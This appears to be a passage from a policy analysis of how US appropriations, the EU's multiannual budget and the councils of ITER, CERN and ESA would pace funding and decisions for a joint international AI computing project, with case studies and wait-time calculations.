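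US funding for ITER has since fallen again, from $240 million in fiscal 2024 to $200 million in 2025 and $170.7 million in 2026. In the fiscal 2027 budget, the Office of Management and Budget called ITER "overbudget" and proposed cutting its funding and spending the savings on domestic fusion technologies. The House Appropriations Committee rejected the cut and recommended slightly more than the 2026 amount.

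Through fiscal 2026, Congress has appropriated about $3.3 billion for the American share of ITER, half of the estimated total. If it accepted the President's request of $77.5 million for 2027, appropriations would have to average around $250 million a year after that for the project to finish on time. Neither the 2026 appropriation nor the 2027 request includes money for cash payments to the ITER organization.

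### How much of ITER's delay came from American money

American funding shortfalls probably explain little of ITER's delay. Construction was originally planned to finish in 2016, and by 2024 the date for full operation had moved to 2039. The Congressional Research Service attributes the delays to difficult engineering, the division of components among many partners, management problems, cost overruns and the COVID-19 pandemic, and does not list American underpayment. China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea have the same ownership share as the United States, and all five were paying what they owed in 2017, according to an ITER spokesman quoted by AIP.

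After the 2017 cut, ITER's director-general, Bernard Bigot, went to Washington that December to ask for the money and warned that late American components would delay the whole project. ITER's spokesman said the overall schedule should not suffer if the United States made up the shortfall in 2018, because the American office had rearranged its work to protect the most urgent deliveries. The statements are compatible, because one year's cut did limited damage but several in a row would have made the components late.

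The causes of cost growth are harder to separate within the American share. The Department of Energy lists funding constraints among the reasons for the early growth, alongside design changes, regulation and poor management at ITER, but does not say how much each contributed. ITER's problems also affected American funding, since its delays and overruns gave Congress and the White House reasons to pay less.

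ITER's own delays may also have hidden the effect of American delays. A component that arrives a year late does not hold up a reactor that is already many years behind, but it might have delayed one that was on schedule.

Delay was also fairly cheap. The department estimated in 2016 that the American share of construction would cost $4.65 billion if ITER first produced plasma in 2025, with payments of up to $275 million a year. If it started in 2028, the total would be $4.76 billion, about 2 per cent more, but the highest annual payment would fall to $250 million. In AI, by contrast, committing to chips and training methods six months too early would roughly double the cost of the same result, at the growth rates Epoch AI reports.

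A missing American contribution would be easier to replace in a joint AI project than in ITER. ITER's members mostly contribute components rather than cash, and qualifying a new company to build a part can take years. If the United States failed to pay for its share of a computing cluster, another member could buy similar chips, provided it had the money and the supplier had stock.

### A request made in March 2027

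Suppose that a joint cluster already exists and that the United States contributes $1 billion a year. In mid-March 2027 the project asks it to contribute $2 billion, and the American agency and the President agree at once. The deadline for the fiscal 2028 budget passed in February, so unless that budget is late again the President has to send Congress an amendment or ask for extra money in a separate bill. The earliest date on which the agency could commit the second billion depends on what Congress does:

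| Action by Congress | Earliest date | Time from request |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the money to a funding bill that must pass by 31 March 2027 | Around 1 April 2027 | 2 weeks |
| Passes a separate bill as quickly as the 2026 stopgap | End of April 2027 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Passes the fiscal 2028 appropriation on time | 1 October 2027 | 6½ months |
| Passes it as late as the Energy Department's fiscal 2026 appropriation | 23 January 2028 | 10 months |
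| Uses a stopgap for all of fiscal 2028, then passes the 2029 appropriation on time | 1 October 2028 | 18½ months |

The first date requires a good deal of luck, because the stopgap now under discussion would have to run to 31 March and negotiators would have to accept a new item two weeks before the deadline. A separate bill could be nearly as quick if both parties treated the request as an emergency, but opponents could use the Senate's 60-vote rule to block it.

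Without an emergency, January 2028 seems a more realistic date than October 2027. A full-year stopgap is also a real possibility, since Congress funded all of fiscal 2025 that way. After the President signs an appropriation, the Office of Management and Budget must release the money to the agency, which can take up to another month.

By January 2028 the extra money might only maintain the American position. If chips improved at Epoch's rate, $2 billion would buy about 2.6 times as much computing capacity as $1 billion did in March 2027. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months, the largest site would be about 2.8 times as large as in March 2027.

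### Ways around the annual cycle

Congress can let an agency keep money for several years, or until the agency has spent it. Such funds do not lapse on 30 September, and the agency can keep using them during a shutdown. Multi-year funds can still expire eventually. Some federal broadband funds were due to expire at the end of September 2026, so section 125 of the stopgap cancelled the uncommitted balance and granted the same amount for another year.

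A later Congress can also take back money that an agency has not legally committed. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave several Energy Department programmes money to spend over several years. In July 2025 Congress cancelled all the uncommitted balances. ITER had received $256 million from the law and lost none of it, because the department had already committed the full amount.

This creates a problem for a joint AI project, which would benefit from holding money in reserve and choosing chips as late as possible. Congress could take the money back at any time until the agency had committed it. A contract for a set amount of computing capacity that left the chip model open could reduce the conflict, though the supplier would probably charge for that flexibility.

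Advance appropriations go further than long-lived funds because Congress votes now for money that becomes available in later fiscal years. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 funded energy programmes this way. The fiscal 2027 budget proposed to cancel $15.2 billion of that money and move another $4.7 billion to other purposes, including the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office. The House committee left the transfers out of its bill. With an advance appropriation, a project does not have to wait for a new vote each year, but a new administration can still try to redirect the money.

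With a multiyear contract, an agency can order several years' production at once, usually at a lower price. The Navy bought its Virginia-class submarines for fiscal 2019 to 2023 under one such contract. Congress still had to appropriate money each year, and the government would have owed compensation if it had cancelled the contract. The contract did not fix the final price, and the fiscal 2027 stopgap contains up to $561 million for cost increases on Virginia-class submarines that Congress first funded in fiscal 2019.

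Multiyear military contracts legally require a stable design and an expectation that the agency's needs will stay much the same. Submarines fit these conditions better than AI chips do. A project could meet them more easily for its buildings and power equipment than for its chips. The Department of Defense also can't begin some of these contracts under a stopgap funding bill, so a project that missed the full-year appropriation could lose the contract too.

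Congress can also write exceptions, which budget officials call anomalies, into the stopgap. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) lets the Energy Department preserve a contract for more electrical capacity at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and lets the government spend fast enough to keep a new generation of weather satellites on their launch schedule. It also exempts the Treasury from the bar on new activities so that it can host meetings of the G7, the group of large advanced economies. This last exception is closest to what a joint AI project would need, because it pays for a new activity that the United States has promised to other governments.

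For the request in March 2027, an exception would be the quickest of these options unless the agency already held uncommitted money. But the project would have to know what it needed before negotiators finished the text. The Senate committee's draft of the current stopgap was ready on 2 August 2026 and the law runs to 11 December, so a need that arose in mid-August would probably have had to wait about four months for the next stopgap. An exception also normally expires with its stopgap, and Congress cannot grant one this way if it passes no stopgap.

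## The European Union's seven-year budget and its AI computing plans

The EU sets its spending limits for seven years at a time, while the US Congress votes on most research money every year. A European project that is in the plan from the start therefore has dependable funding for longer than an American one. But a project proposed partway through must be funded within limits that governments have already agreed. This happened with the AI gigafactories, large computing sites for training advanced AI models, which the European Commission proposed in the fifth year of a seven-year budget.

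### How the budget works

The Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) is the EU's seven-year budget plan. It caps total commitments and total payments for each year, as well as the amount for each broad spending category, called a heading. A commitment is a legal obligation, such as a contract or a grant, and the resulting payments can come years later. The current framework covers 2021 to 2027 and totals €1,216 billion, according to the Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget*. EU budgets are small next to national ones, at around 1 to 1.2 per cent of gross national income.

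The heads of state or government first negotiate the framework's main figures in the European Council. Ministers from all 27 member states must then approve the framework unanimously in the Council of the EU. It also needs the consent of the European Parliament, which can accept or reject it but can't amend it. A separate law determines where the EU's revenue comes from. That law also needs unanimity among ministers, and every member state must then ratify it.

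The framework limits spending but does not authorize any. Each programme, such as those for research or farming, needs its own law, which the Council and Parliament usually adopt together. They also agree on an annual budget within the framework's ceilings. Legislators can write much of a programme law early, but its financial terms depend on the framework talks, so a late deal delays the programmes too.

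### The negotiations for 2028 to 2034

The Commission proposed the next framework almost two and a half years before its money would become available. The Council's presidency, which passes to a different member state every six months, then drafted a "negotiating box", a text listing the points the leaders have to settle.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | The Commission proposes nearly €2 trillion |
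| 9 December 2025 | Denmark presents the first negotiating box, without overall figures |
| 11 June 2026 | Cyprus adds figures, about 2 per cent below the Commission's proposal |
| October 2026 | Ireland's smaller compromise fails to win agreement |
| 21 November 2026 | European Council President António Costa proposes €1.78 trillion, about 10 per cent below the Commission's proposal |
| 26–27 November 2026 | A special summit ends without a deal |
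| 17–18 December 2026 | The leaders plan to resume talks |
| 2027 | The Council and Parliament would adopt the programme laws |
| 1 January 2028 | Spending would begin |

From 7 January to 2 June 2026, a working party on the budget met 15 times and the member states' ambassadors discussed the budget five times, according to the Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026). These discussions did not commit any government, because the presidency worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

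In November seven countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, wanted a smaller budget. Another 17, including Italy, Poland, Romania and Spain, wanted to protect farm subsidies and regional funding. According to Zhu and colleagues, Germany also made its support for the budget depend on all 27 countries helping to finance a new loan to Ukraine, although the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia wanted to stay out of it. Because the budget needs every government's consent, any of them can tie it to an unrelated dispute.

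The talks may not resume quickly if the December summit fails too. France votes for a new president in April and May 2027, and President Emmanuel Macron said he would not be in a position to reopen the budget talks after 31 December, according to ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026). Macron's successor would take over in the second half of 2027, leaving less than six months for legislation that the leaders had planned to spend a full year on.

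Between the Commission's proposal and the failed November summit, three American companies released at least eleven models at or near the frontier: three from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, and five from Google. This count excludes other developers and several smaller updates.

For a budget, the growth of data centres matters more than the number of releases. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has been doubling every seven months. If this continues, the largest site in January 2028 will have about 19 times the capacity of the largest in July 2025. A sum that looked generous when the Commission proposed it could be modest by the time the EU can spend it.

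### Finding money and legal authority for the gigafactories

On 9 April 2025 the Commission launched the AI Continent Action Plan, which included AI gigafactories, computing sites much larger than the AI factories the EU already supported. The best AI factories can mainly develop "middle-range" models, according to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). A gigafactory would need at least three to four times as many advanced chips.

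The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments, was the obvious organization to run the scheme. But the 2021 law governing EuroHPC did not give it enough power to support gigafactories. On 15 July 2025, the Commission proposed amending the law, one day before it proposed the EU's next seven-year budget.

The amendment let the EU give EuroHPC extra money from existing programmes, as long as national governments or other members at least matched any extra contribution for gigafactories. Governments could pay their share with unspent money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but they had to transfer it irrevocably by 31 August 2026. If a government's site then lost the competition, EuroHPC could still spend the money on that site or on another AI or quantum project the government had named.

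The Council settled its position on the amendment on 9 December 2025. Parliament, which only had to give an opinion, supported it by 604 votes to 37 the following week. Under the usual rules the law would have taken effect on 9 February 2026 at the earliest, leaving governments less time to arrange their recovery money. On 17 December officials therefore asked the delegations whether they objected to a faster start, and none had by the deadline two days later. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) recommended adoption by written procedure (by correspondence instead of at a meeting). The law took effect on 20 January 2026, six months after the Commission proposed it.

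These shortcuts saved twenty days. EuroHPC JU had told governments it planned to invite bids in "February 2026 or later", but it did not do so until 30 July. It first needed a joint procurement agreement with the governments helping to pay, and each government that wanted a site had to promise its share. Eighteen member states had signed by the time the call opened, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

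### How much of the money is secure

The EU plans to support up to seven gigafactories, in two phases. The current MFF covers the first phase, while the second depends on the next one. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a presentation to companies six weeks before the call, gave these preliminary figures:

| | Each of four medium sites | Each of three large sites | All seven sites |
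|---|---|---|---|
| EU money from the current MFF | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money expected from the next MFF | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Minimum chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |

National governments would match the EU's contribution, bringing the public total to €10 billion. Four fifths of the EU's share depends on a budget that EU leaders have not agreed. When the call opened, Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) also counted only about €1 billion as a firm EU commitment.

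The Commission expects the public money to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. EuroHPC and the governments will buy computing time from the sites but will start paying only after a site is ready to operate, so investors have to pay for construction before they receive any public money. They also have to plan the expansion without knowing whether the EU can pay its part.

According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026), the seven sites would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. They would still be small by American standards. Epoch expected xAI's Colossus 2 site alone to match 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips, the unit used in the presentation. The seven gigafactories together would have less than half of that at their minimum full size, and about 16 per cent in the first phase, although bidders score better if they offer more chips.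 At Epoch's typical price of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, the whole €30 billion would pay for about three quarters of a gigawatt.

### Delays to the call

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers three weeks before the original deadline is only weak evidence that investors had lost interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

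On 5 November EuroHPC again extended the bid deadline for the four medium sites, to 4 February 2027, but kept 3 December for the three large sites. It wanted to give all member states time to finish their national budgets and confirm what they would pay, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Its earlier guidance required final funding promises six weeks before bids closed, which moves the date for those promises from 1 October under the original deadline, when many parliaments had yet to vote on their 2027 budgets, to 24 December under the new one.

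The June presentation allowed about two months between the close of bidding and the signing of contracts. On that schedule, the medium sites would get contracts around April 2027. EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports that they would then have up to 18 months to begin operating. The last could therefore open in October 2028, three and a half years after the action plan. Expanding to full size could take up to another year after the new money arrived.

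The seven-year budget explains only part of this delay. EuroHPC also lacked legal authority for the first nine months, and it postponed the medium sites because of national budgets, which governments adopt every year. The MFF mainly affected how much money was available. Even if every government had wanted to pay for full-size sites in 2026, the EU could not have promised its share without revising the current framework or agreeing on the next one. The whole European timetable is about as long as the construction time of the slowest one-gigawatt sites that Epoch tracks in the United States, but the European sites would be far smaller.

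### How the EU can change course within seven years

Budget officials set the MFF's ceiling for each heading a little above planned spending, and the difference, called a margin, is available for new needs. The EU also has special instruments that let it spend above the ceilings. The June 2026 negotiating box shows how these would work from 2028, but the amounts are still open to negotiation.

The largest fixed amount for unforeseen needs in the proposal is the Flexibility Instrument, at €2 billion a year in 2025 prices, or about 0.8 per cent of average yearly spending under the proposed ceilings. Unused money would remain available for two more years, so the EU could have €6 billion available after two years of not using it. That would cover about 15 per cent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, based on Epoch's estimate. From 2029, fines and cancelled commitments could add to the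 amount.

Two other tools move money between years or headings. The EU could carry over unused margins from one year to raise the limit on commitments in later years. As a last resort, it could exceed a ceiling in an emergency if it cut the margins elsewhere by the same amount. Both tools depend on the EU having spent less than the limits allow, so they would provide little when every heading was under pressure.

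The EU can also transfer money between and within programmes. Under the draft, spending on a multi-year programme could be up to 20 per cent above or below the indicative amount in its law. A programme with €10 billion could therefore receive up to €2 billion more over seven years without a new law, as long as the budget's ceilings allowed it. The rule would not apply to amounts reserved for individual member states.

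For larger changes, governments have to revise the framework itself. The Commission proposed a mid-term revision in June 2023, and EU leaders agreed to it in February 2024. By the Council's count, it added €64.6 billion for priorities including Ukraine and migration. The revision still needed unanimity, but it took less than eight months and covered only a few subjects.

The pandemic recovery fund was larger and was agreed faster. The Commission proposed it in May 2020, and EU leaders agreed on it that July after a summit that ran for more than four days. The fund was worth €807 billion in current prices, two thirds as much as the regular seven-year budget. However, the EU could not borrow the money until every member state had ratified the new revenue law, which took until the end of May 2021.

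| Decision | Amount | Time from the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery fund, 2020–21 | €807 billion | 2 months to the leaders' agreement, 12 to the last ratification |
| Change to EuroHPC's law, 2025–26 | About €1 billion for gigafactories | 6 months to entry into force |
| Mid-term revision, 2023–24 | €64.6 billion | 7 to 8 months to the leaders' agreement |
| MFF for 2028–2034 | €1.78 trillion to nearly €2 trillion | At least 17 months to the leaders' agreement, 29 to first spending |

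The leaders agreed on the recovery fund in a third of the time it took to change EuroHPC's law, even though the fund involved about 800 times as much money, so the size of the sum does not explain these differences. The pandemic had struck every member state at once, and borrowing allowed governments to spend without first deciding whose programmes to cut. An advance in AI by a foreign company would probably not create the same urgency among the 27 governments.

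The EU made a quick decision to borrow in 2020 partly by postponing the argument about who would pay. The Commission's proposal for 2028 to 2034 sets aside €149.3 billion to repay recovery-fund debt, according to the European Parliament's *Next long-term EU budget* (2026). That is about 8 per cent of the total. *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget* (Wahl, 2026) reports that ministers discussed the repayment in May 2026 but could not agree on it.

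### What the next budget would loosen

The Commission wants to make the budget easier to adjust. It has proposed four headings instead of seven, with fewer, larger programmes. Each member state would write a single plan for regional development, farming, fisheries, migration and security, replacing several programmes. Officials could move money between these purposes more easily because fewer transfers would cross a legal boundary. A programme for AI computing could also grow within a larger heading for competitiveness and security.

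Parliament worries that larger programmes would give legislators less control over how the EU spends its money. It wants separate amounts for farming, regional development and social policy, and insists that simplification must not weaken transparency or democratic oversight. It also asked for a budget about 10 per cent larger than the Commission proposed. The European Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, demanded that regions be able to object if national governments write the new plans without them.

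National governments also have objections. At a ministers' meeting in March 2026, many of them asked for a greater role in designing programmes and setting priorities. Countries that want to protect farm and regional funding have another reason for caution, because officials who can move money easily may move it out of those programmes. Others, including Germany, want a modernized budget that spends more on competitiveness but is smaller overall. Costa's November compromise would cut the Commission's proposal for competitiveness, prosperity and security by about 16 per cent.

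To address the governments' concerns, the June negotiating box would involve them more closely in the yearly work programmes. It also contains a provisional plan for an annual review, in which the Commission would report on possible priorities each December, discuss them with Parliament and the Council, and take the outcome into account when drafting the next yearly budget. This could be slow for a new AI need. One that arose in January 2029 would enter that December's report and then the budget negotiated in 2030, for spending in 2031. A reserve or a transfer could be quicker, but closer involvement of national governments may add a step there too.

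### The value of money that governments cannot easily withdraw

A seven-year plan protects long projects from changes of government. Marine Le Pen, a leading candidate in the French presidential election, has said she would halve France's net contribution to the EU budget. If EU leaders agree on the 2028–2034 framework before the election and complete the laws, a new French president could not change it alone, because any revision of the ceilings or the revenue rules would need the consent of every other government. A president who withheld the money would break EU law.

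The EU's yearly budgets can vary, but the draft rules would keep a programme's total funding over its lifetime within 20 per cent of the planned amount. ITER had no such protection when Congress cut the American contribution for fiscal 2017. Commitments add further security because they let the EU sign a contract under one seven-year budget and pay for it under the next, so money from the 2021–2027 budget can buy computing time at gigafactories that open in 2028.

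A late agreement would weaken this protection but not end it. Under Article 312 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, if governments have not adopted a new framework, the spending ceilings from the final year of the old one continue. This protects the EU better than the United States, where a lapse in funding can shut down the government. But many of the current programme laws cover only the years to 2027, and a ceiling does not authorise spending on an expired programme. The second phase of the gigafactories would also have no new money.

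Predictable funding suits the long-lasting parts of a joint AI project, such as buildings, power connections and staff, but it is less suited to staying at the frontier. If the cost of a leading cluster kept growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, as Abecassis and colleagues assumed, the share that a fixed yearly sum could cover would fall to little more than a quarter of its original level after two years. With an annual budget, Congress can respond to that growth each year, though it can also cut the money.

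The date of a request therefore matters as much as its size. Governments with a credible plan for a joint project in 2026 could ask the EU to include it in the seven-year budget that runs until 2034. If they proposed the same project in 2029, they would have to fund it from reserves and transfers or get all 27 member states to agree to revise the budget. Otherwise, they would have to wait for the next budget, which the Commission would have to propose by July 2032 for spending from 2035.

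## How often governing councils meet and what they can do between meetings

After governments fund a joint project, its governing council has to decide how to use the money. The councils of ITER, CERN and the European Space Agency (ESA) meet between two and about seven times a year. A matter that arises between meetings may wait between two weeks and about seven months for the next one, though CERN and ESA can call an extraordinary session at about ten days' notice. Once their delegates have met, governments can take far longer than that to agree.

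### The calendars of three councils

The ITER Council consists of representatives of the project's seven members. The founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), requires the Council to meet twice a year unless it decides otherwise. According to ITER's *Governance week* (2026), the meetings are typically in June and November and cover progress, budgets, risks and recommendations from advisory committees. Nearly 100 people attended the two-day meeting in June 2024 (ITER, *Updated baseline presented*, 2024). The treaty's article on the Council sets no deadline for meeting papers and leaves procedure to rules that the members adopt unanimously.

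CERN's Council meets about five times a year, although its rules of procedure, in force since July 2023, require only one ordinary session (CERN, 2023). Its 210th session was scheduled for December 2022 (CERN, 2022) and its 225th for December 2025 (CERN, 2025). The Council tries to fix its dates two years ahead. The agenda for its December 2024 session, for example, included the timetable for 2026 (CERN, 2024).

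CERN's director-general sends out the agenda at least 21 days before an ordinary session, and papers are due 14 days before it. If a decision can't wait for the next session, papers are due seven days before, and the Council can accept a later one only if no member state objects. A government that wants a paper prepared has to ask a month ahead. The president must first notify members of a membership application, or an amendment to CERN's founding convention, at least three months before it appears on an agenda.

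The European Space Agency's rules are similar. ESA must hold at least two council meetings a year and send out the agenda and papers a fortnight before each one. A member state that wants to add an item must write three weeks before the meeting. Delegates can also add items on the day, but can decide on them only if every delegation agrees. ESA's council held its 347th meeting in June 2026, according to Space & Defense's *Key outcomes of the 347th ESA Council meeting* (2026). The agency was founded in 1975, so its council has averaged nearly seven meetings a year, more than three times the minimum.

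About every three years, government ministers attend ESA's council in place of the usual delegates and set the agency's programmes and funding. At the council's June 2026 meeting, the member states agreed to hold an interim ministerial meeting to draw up a plan for European space exploration, but even this extra meeting was set for December, about six months later.

Preparatory committees can delay a council's decision to a later session. At CERN, some proposals need a positive recommendation from the Finance Committee. If the committee withholds it, the Council discusses the proposal but sends it back to CERN's management or the committee without voting. The Council can vote without the recommendation only after the committee has turned the proposal down a second time. This adds about ten weeks if the proposal returns at the next session.

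### How long a matter waits for a meeting

With *T* weeks between meetings and papers due *d* weeks ahead, the average wait in weeks is

*T*/2 + *d*.

The longest wait is *T* + *d* weeks, which happens when a need arises just after the deadline for papers. A decision that needs two meetings takes another *T* weeks. Writing the paper adds further time.

ITER's meetings come at uneven intervals. The gap was 30 weeks between November 2024 and June 2025, then 22 weeks between June and November 2025. A need is more likely to arise during the longer gap, so the average wait for the next deadline is

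(*T*₁² + *T*₂²) / 2(*T*₁ + *T*₂),

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the two gaps. This gives 13.3 weeks, barely more than the 13 weeks that even spacing would give, but the longest wait for a deadline rises from 26 weeks to 30.

| Council | Weeks between meetings | Papers due, weeks ahead | Average wait, weeks | Longest wait, weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, meeting in June and November | 22 and 30 | *d* | 13.3 + *d* | 30 + *d* |
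| CERN, minimum under its rules | 52 | 2 | 28 | 54 |
| CERN, at its rate from 2022 to 2025 | 10.4 | 2 | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| ESA, minimum under its rules | 26 | 2 | 15 | 28 |
| ESA, at its average rate since 1975 | 7.7 | 2 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| ESA's ministers, meeting every three years | 156 | 2 | 80 | 158 |

If ITER's papers were due two weeks before a meeting, as they are at CERN and ESA, its average wait would be a little over 15 weeks. The figures for CERN and ESA are slightly too low if some of the numbered meetings were extraordinary sessions. For example, if CERN held only four ordinary sessions a year, its average wait would be 8.5 weeks.

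OpenAI and Anthropic left two to three months between frontier models in the winter of 2025–26. A council that met as often as CERN's could usually take up a matter within that time, but one that met as often as ITER's would take longer more often than not.

Adding more meetings shortens the wait by less and less, because the deadline for papers stays the same. If ESA's council doubled its historical rate to nearly 14 meetings a year, the average wait would fall by less than two weeks. But a request for a large new programme would wait an average of 80 weeks for ESA's ministers to meet. In that time, the record computing capacity of a single AI site would grow about sixfold at the rate Epoch AI has measured.

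### Who can call an extraordinary session

CERN's Council meets in extraordinary session at the request of its president or of at least five member states. Members normally get ten days' notice, but the president can waive this in cases of extreme urgency and can choose to hold the meeting online. ESA's chairman can call an extraordinary meeting alone or at the joint request of three member states, with all papers due ten days ahead. At ITER, a member or the director-general can request an extraordinary session, but the Council decides whether to hold one. A single government that sees an emergency therefore has to persuade the chair or other members before any of these councils will meet to discuss it.

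A council that can meet on ten days' notice could intervene during a training run that lasts several weeks. It would be too late for a three-day run on a very large cluster unless its president waived the notice period.

Delegates at a hurried meeting may not yet have instructions, and an extra meeting can end without agreement, as the special EU summit did in November 2026. An early vote is also risky at ESA, because once the council has accepted or rejected a proposal, members can't reconsider it for twelve months unless the majority required for the original decision agrees. A director who pressed for a vote on a chip order before the members were ready could have to wait a year for another vote if the council rejected it.

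### How many governments must agree

Voting rules determine how many governments can hold up a decision after the council has met. CERN's Council decides most matters by a simple majority of the member states that vote. Approving the budget takes two thirds of those voting, and approving a new programme of activities takes two thirds of all member states. Only admitting members and amending the convention require unanimity, but the Council may choose to require consensus for some major decisions, meaning that no member state objects.

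ITER's members must agree unanimously on more decisions, including the project's total budget, changes in how they share the costs, loans and the appointment of the director-general. On other questions, including the annual budget, they try to reach consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted by each member's contribution.

ESA lets its members choose which optional programmes to join, which reduces the number of governments involved in each one. A member state that stays out of such a programme normally has no vote on questions that concern only that programme. If only six of the ten governments in a joint AI project wanted a larger cluster, they could use the same arrangement to order it. The other four could not block the order and would not have to ask their parliaments for money.

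### CERN's decisions on Russia, 2022 to 2024

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Twelve days later, on 8 March, CERN's Council met in extraordinary session, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions until further notice. CERN's present rules require ten days' notice, so under them the invitation would have had to go out by 26 February unless the president waived the requirement.

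The Council took much longer to end existing cooperation. In June 2022 it announced that it intended to end its agreement with Russia when the agreement expired in 2024. It confirmed the decision in December 2023, and the agreement ended on 30 November 2024, almost 33 months after the extraordinary session.

A shortage of meetings can't explain this delay, since at five sessions a year the Council would have met about 13 times in those months. The voting threshold probably doesn't explain it either, because under CERN's current rules, granting observer status and making cooperation agreements both require approval from two thirds of all member states.

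Observer status mainly allows a country to attend the Council, which could restore it at a later session. Ending the agreement was more serious because it took away scientists and equipment that CERN's experiments relied on. The Council announced its intention early and let the agreement run out, which gave the experiments more than two years to find replacements and left the Council time to change course if the war ended. The long wait was therefore partly deliberate, but it also meant that Russian institutes kept working with CERN for nearly three years after the invasion.

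### ITER's new schedule

ITER's 2016 baseline scheduled the reactor's first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, for December 2025. In its annual report for 2023, ITER called that plan "no longer workable". It cited the pandemic's effect on supplies, late delivery of components that nobody had built before, difficulties in assembling them, and defects in parts of the vacuum vessel and in cooling pipes. The director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, had been working on a realistic timetable since taking office two years before the June 2024 council meeting, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*.

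Barabaschi presented the result, Baseline 2024, at that meeting, and the Council received it "for further evaluation" (ITER, 2024). Under the new plan, the magnets will reach full energy in 2036, three years later than previously planned, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a fusion power plant, will start in 2039, four years later than previously planned (IFPiLM, *ITER's new project baseline*).

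In November 2024 the ITER Council endorsed the new plan's "overall approach" and asked the staff to divide the project into phases, with points where members could review it before continuing. It also approved a 2025 budget that followed the new plan (ITER, 2024). In June 2025 the Council reviewed the phased version, and ITER (2025) said work would continue under the first phase, which runs to the end of 2028.

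A year later the Council praised the project's progress under Baseline 2024, but ITER (2026) did not announce approval of the whole plan in its statement after the June meeting. In its *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that provides Europe's share of ITER, likewise describes the baseline as "supported" by the Council in 2024.

The Council's calendar accounts for only a small part of this time. Preparing the plan took about two years. Members then waited 22 weeks for the next regular meeting, when they could have approved the plan. Another 19 months passed between that meeting and June 2026, and the Council met three more times in that period.

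ITER's announcements do not explain why the Council has stopped short of full approval, but money is a likely reason. The total budget needs unanimous approval, and the EU pays almost half the cost of construction. In November 2025, EU auditors estimated that the new plan would cost Fusion for Energy's funders an extra €4.2 billion and warned that the EU's nuclear programme might not be able to sustain the higher payments, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. Fusion for Energy's own figures for 2028 to 2030 are provisional until governments agree on the EU's next seven-year budget. The US Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* explains that the American government was reconsidering ITER's place in its fusion strategy when it requested less money for fiscal 2026. Changing the Council's calendar would not settle the EU's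 budget or the American strategy.

The Council's formal decision came faster in June 2016, when it approved that year's schedule at a regular meeting. But Nuclear Engineering International reported that the members, and in some countries the budget authorities, still had to approve the schedule afterwards. A Council vote in 2024 would not have secured the money either.

Meanwhile, the Council has kept the work going by approving one year's budget and one phase at a time. ITER's *Project performing to schedule and cost* (2025) reports good performance against Baseline 2024 in both 2024 and 2025, with the project slightly ahead of schedule and spending less than planned. A joint AI project could also fund research staff or the first buildings of a data centre in stages. A large chip order would be harder to fund this way, because the supplier would want a commitment for the full amount.

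### Written and silence procedures

Some international bodies can take decisions by written procedure between meetings. The assembly of the International Renewable Energy Agency, for example, can vote by letter or email in extraordinary circumstances, with the same quorum and majorities as at a meeting. The rules of procedure of CERN's and ESA's councils don't include a written procedure. At CERN, a member state can vote only if it has a delegate at the session, and it can't give its vote to another country.

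In a silence procedure, members who don't object by the deadline are counted as consenting. EU officials used a similar method in December 2025 to bring forward the start of the law on AI gigafactories. Governments had already settled the law's content, so most would have had little to study.

Deciding by correspondence removes the wait for the next meeting, which averages three months or more for a council like ITER's. It doesn't shorten the time needed to write the proposal, get instructions from a finance ministry or find the money. It can also slow bargaining. At a CERN session, delegates can vote on an amendment and then on the amended proposal the same day, if the amendment arrived 48 hours before the session or nobody objects to a later one. In a written procedure, the secretariat would have to send out the changed text again and set a new deadline.

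A single objection ends a silence procedure, and the matter then usually goes on the agenda of the next meeting. A government can use this to delay a decision that it would lose in a vote. The more members a council has, the more likely an objection becomes. If each of *n* members objects with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Suppose that members have *s* weeks to object and that a matter sent to a meeting waits another *W* weeks on average. The average time to a decision is then

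*s* + [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ] × *W*,

assuming that the council settles the matter at its first meeting.

If each member has a 5 per cent chance of objecting and three weeks to reply, a council of seven would reach agreement by silence 70 per cent of the time. If that council met every 26 weeks, with papers due two weeks ahead, the silence procedure would halve the average wait for a decision, from 15 weeks to 7.5. A council of 25 would reach agreement by silence only 28 per cent of the time. If it met as often as CERN's council, the average wait with the procedure would be 8.2 weeks, a week longer than if the secretariat had waited for the next meeting.

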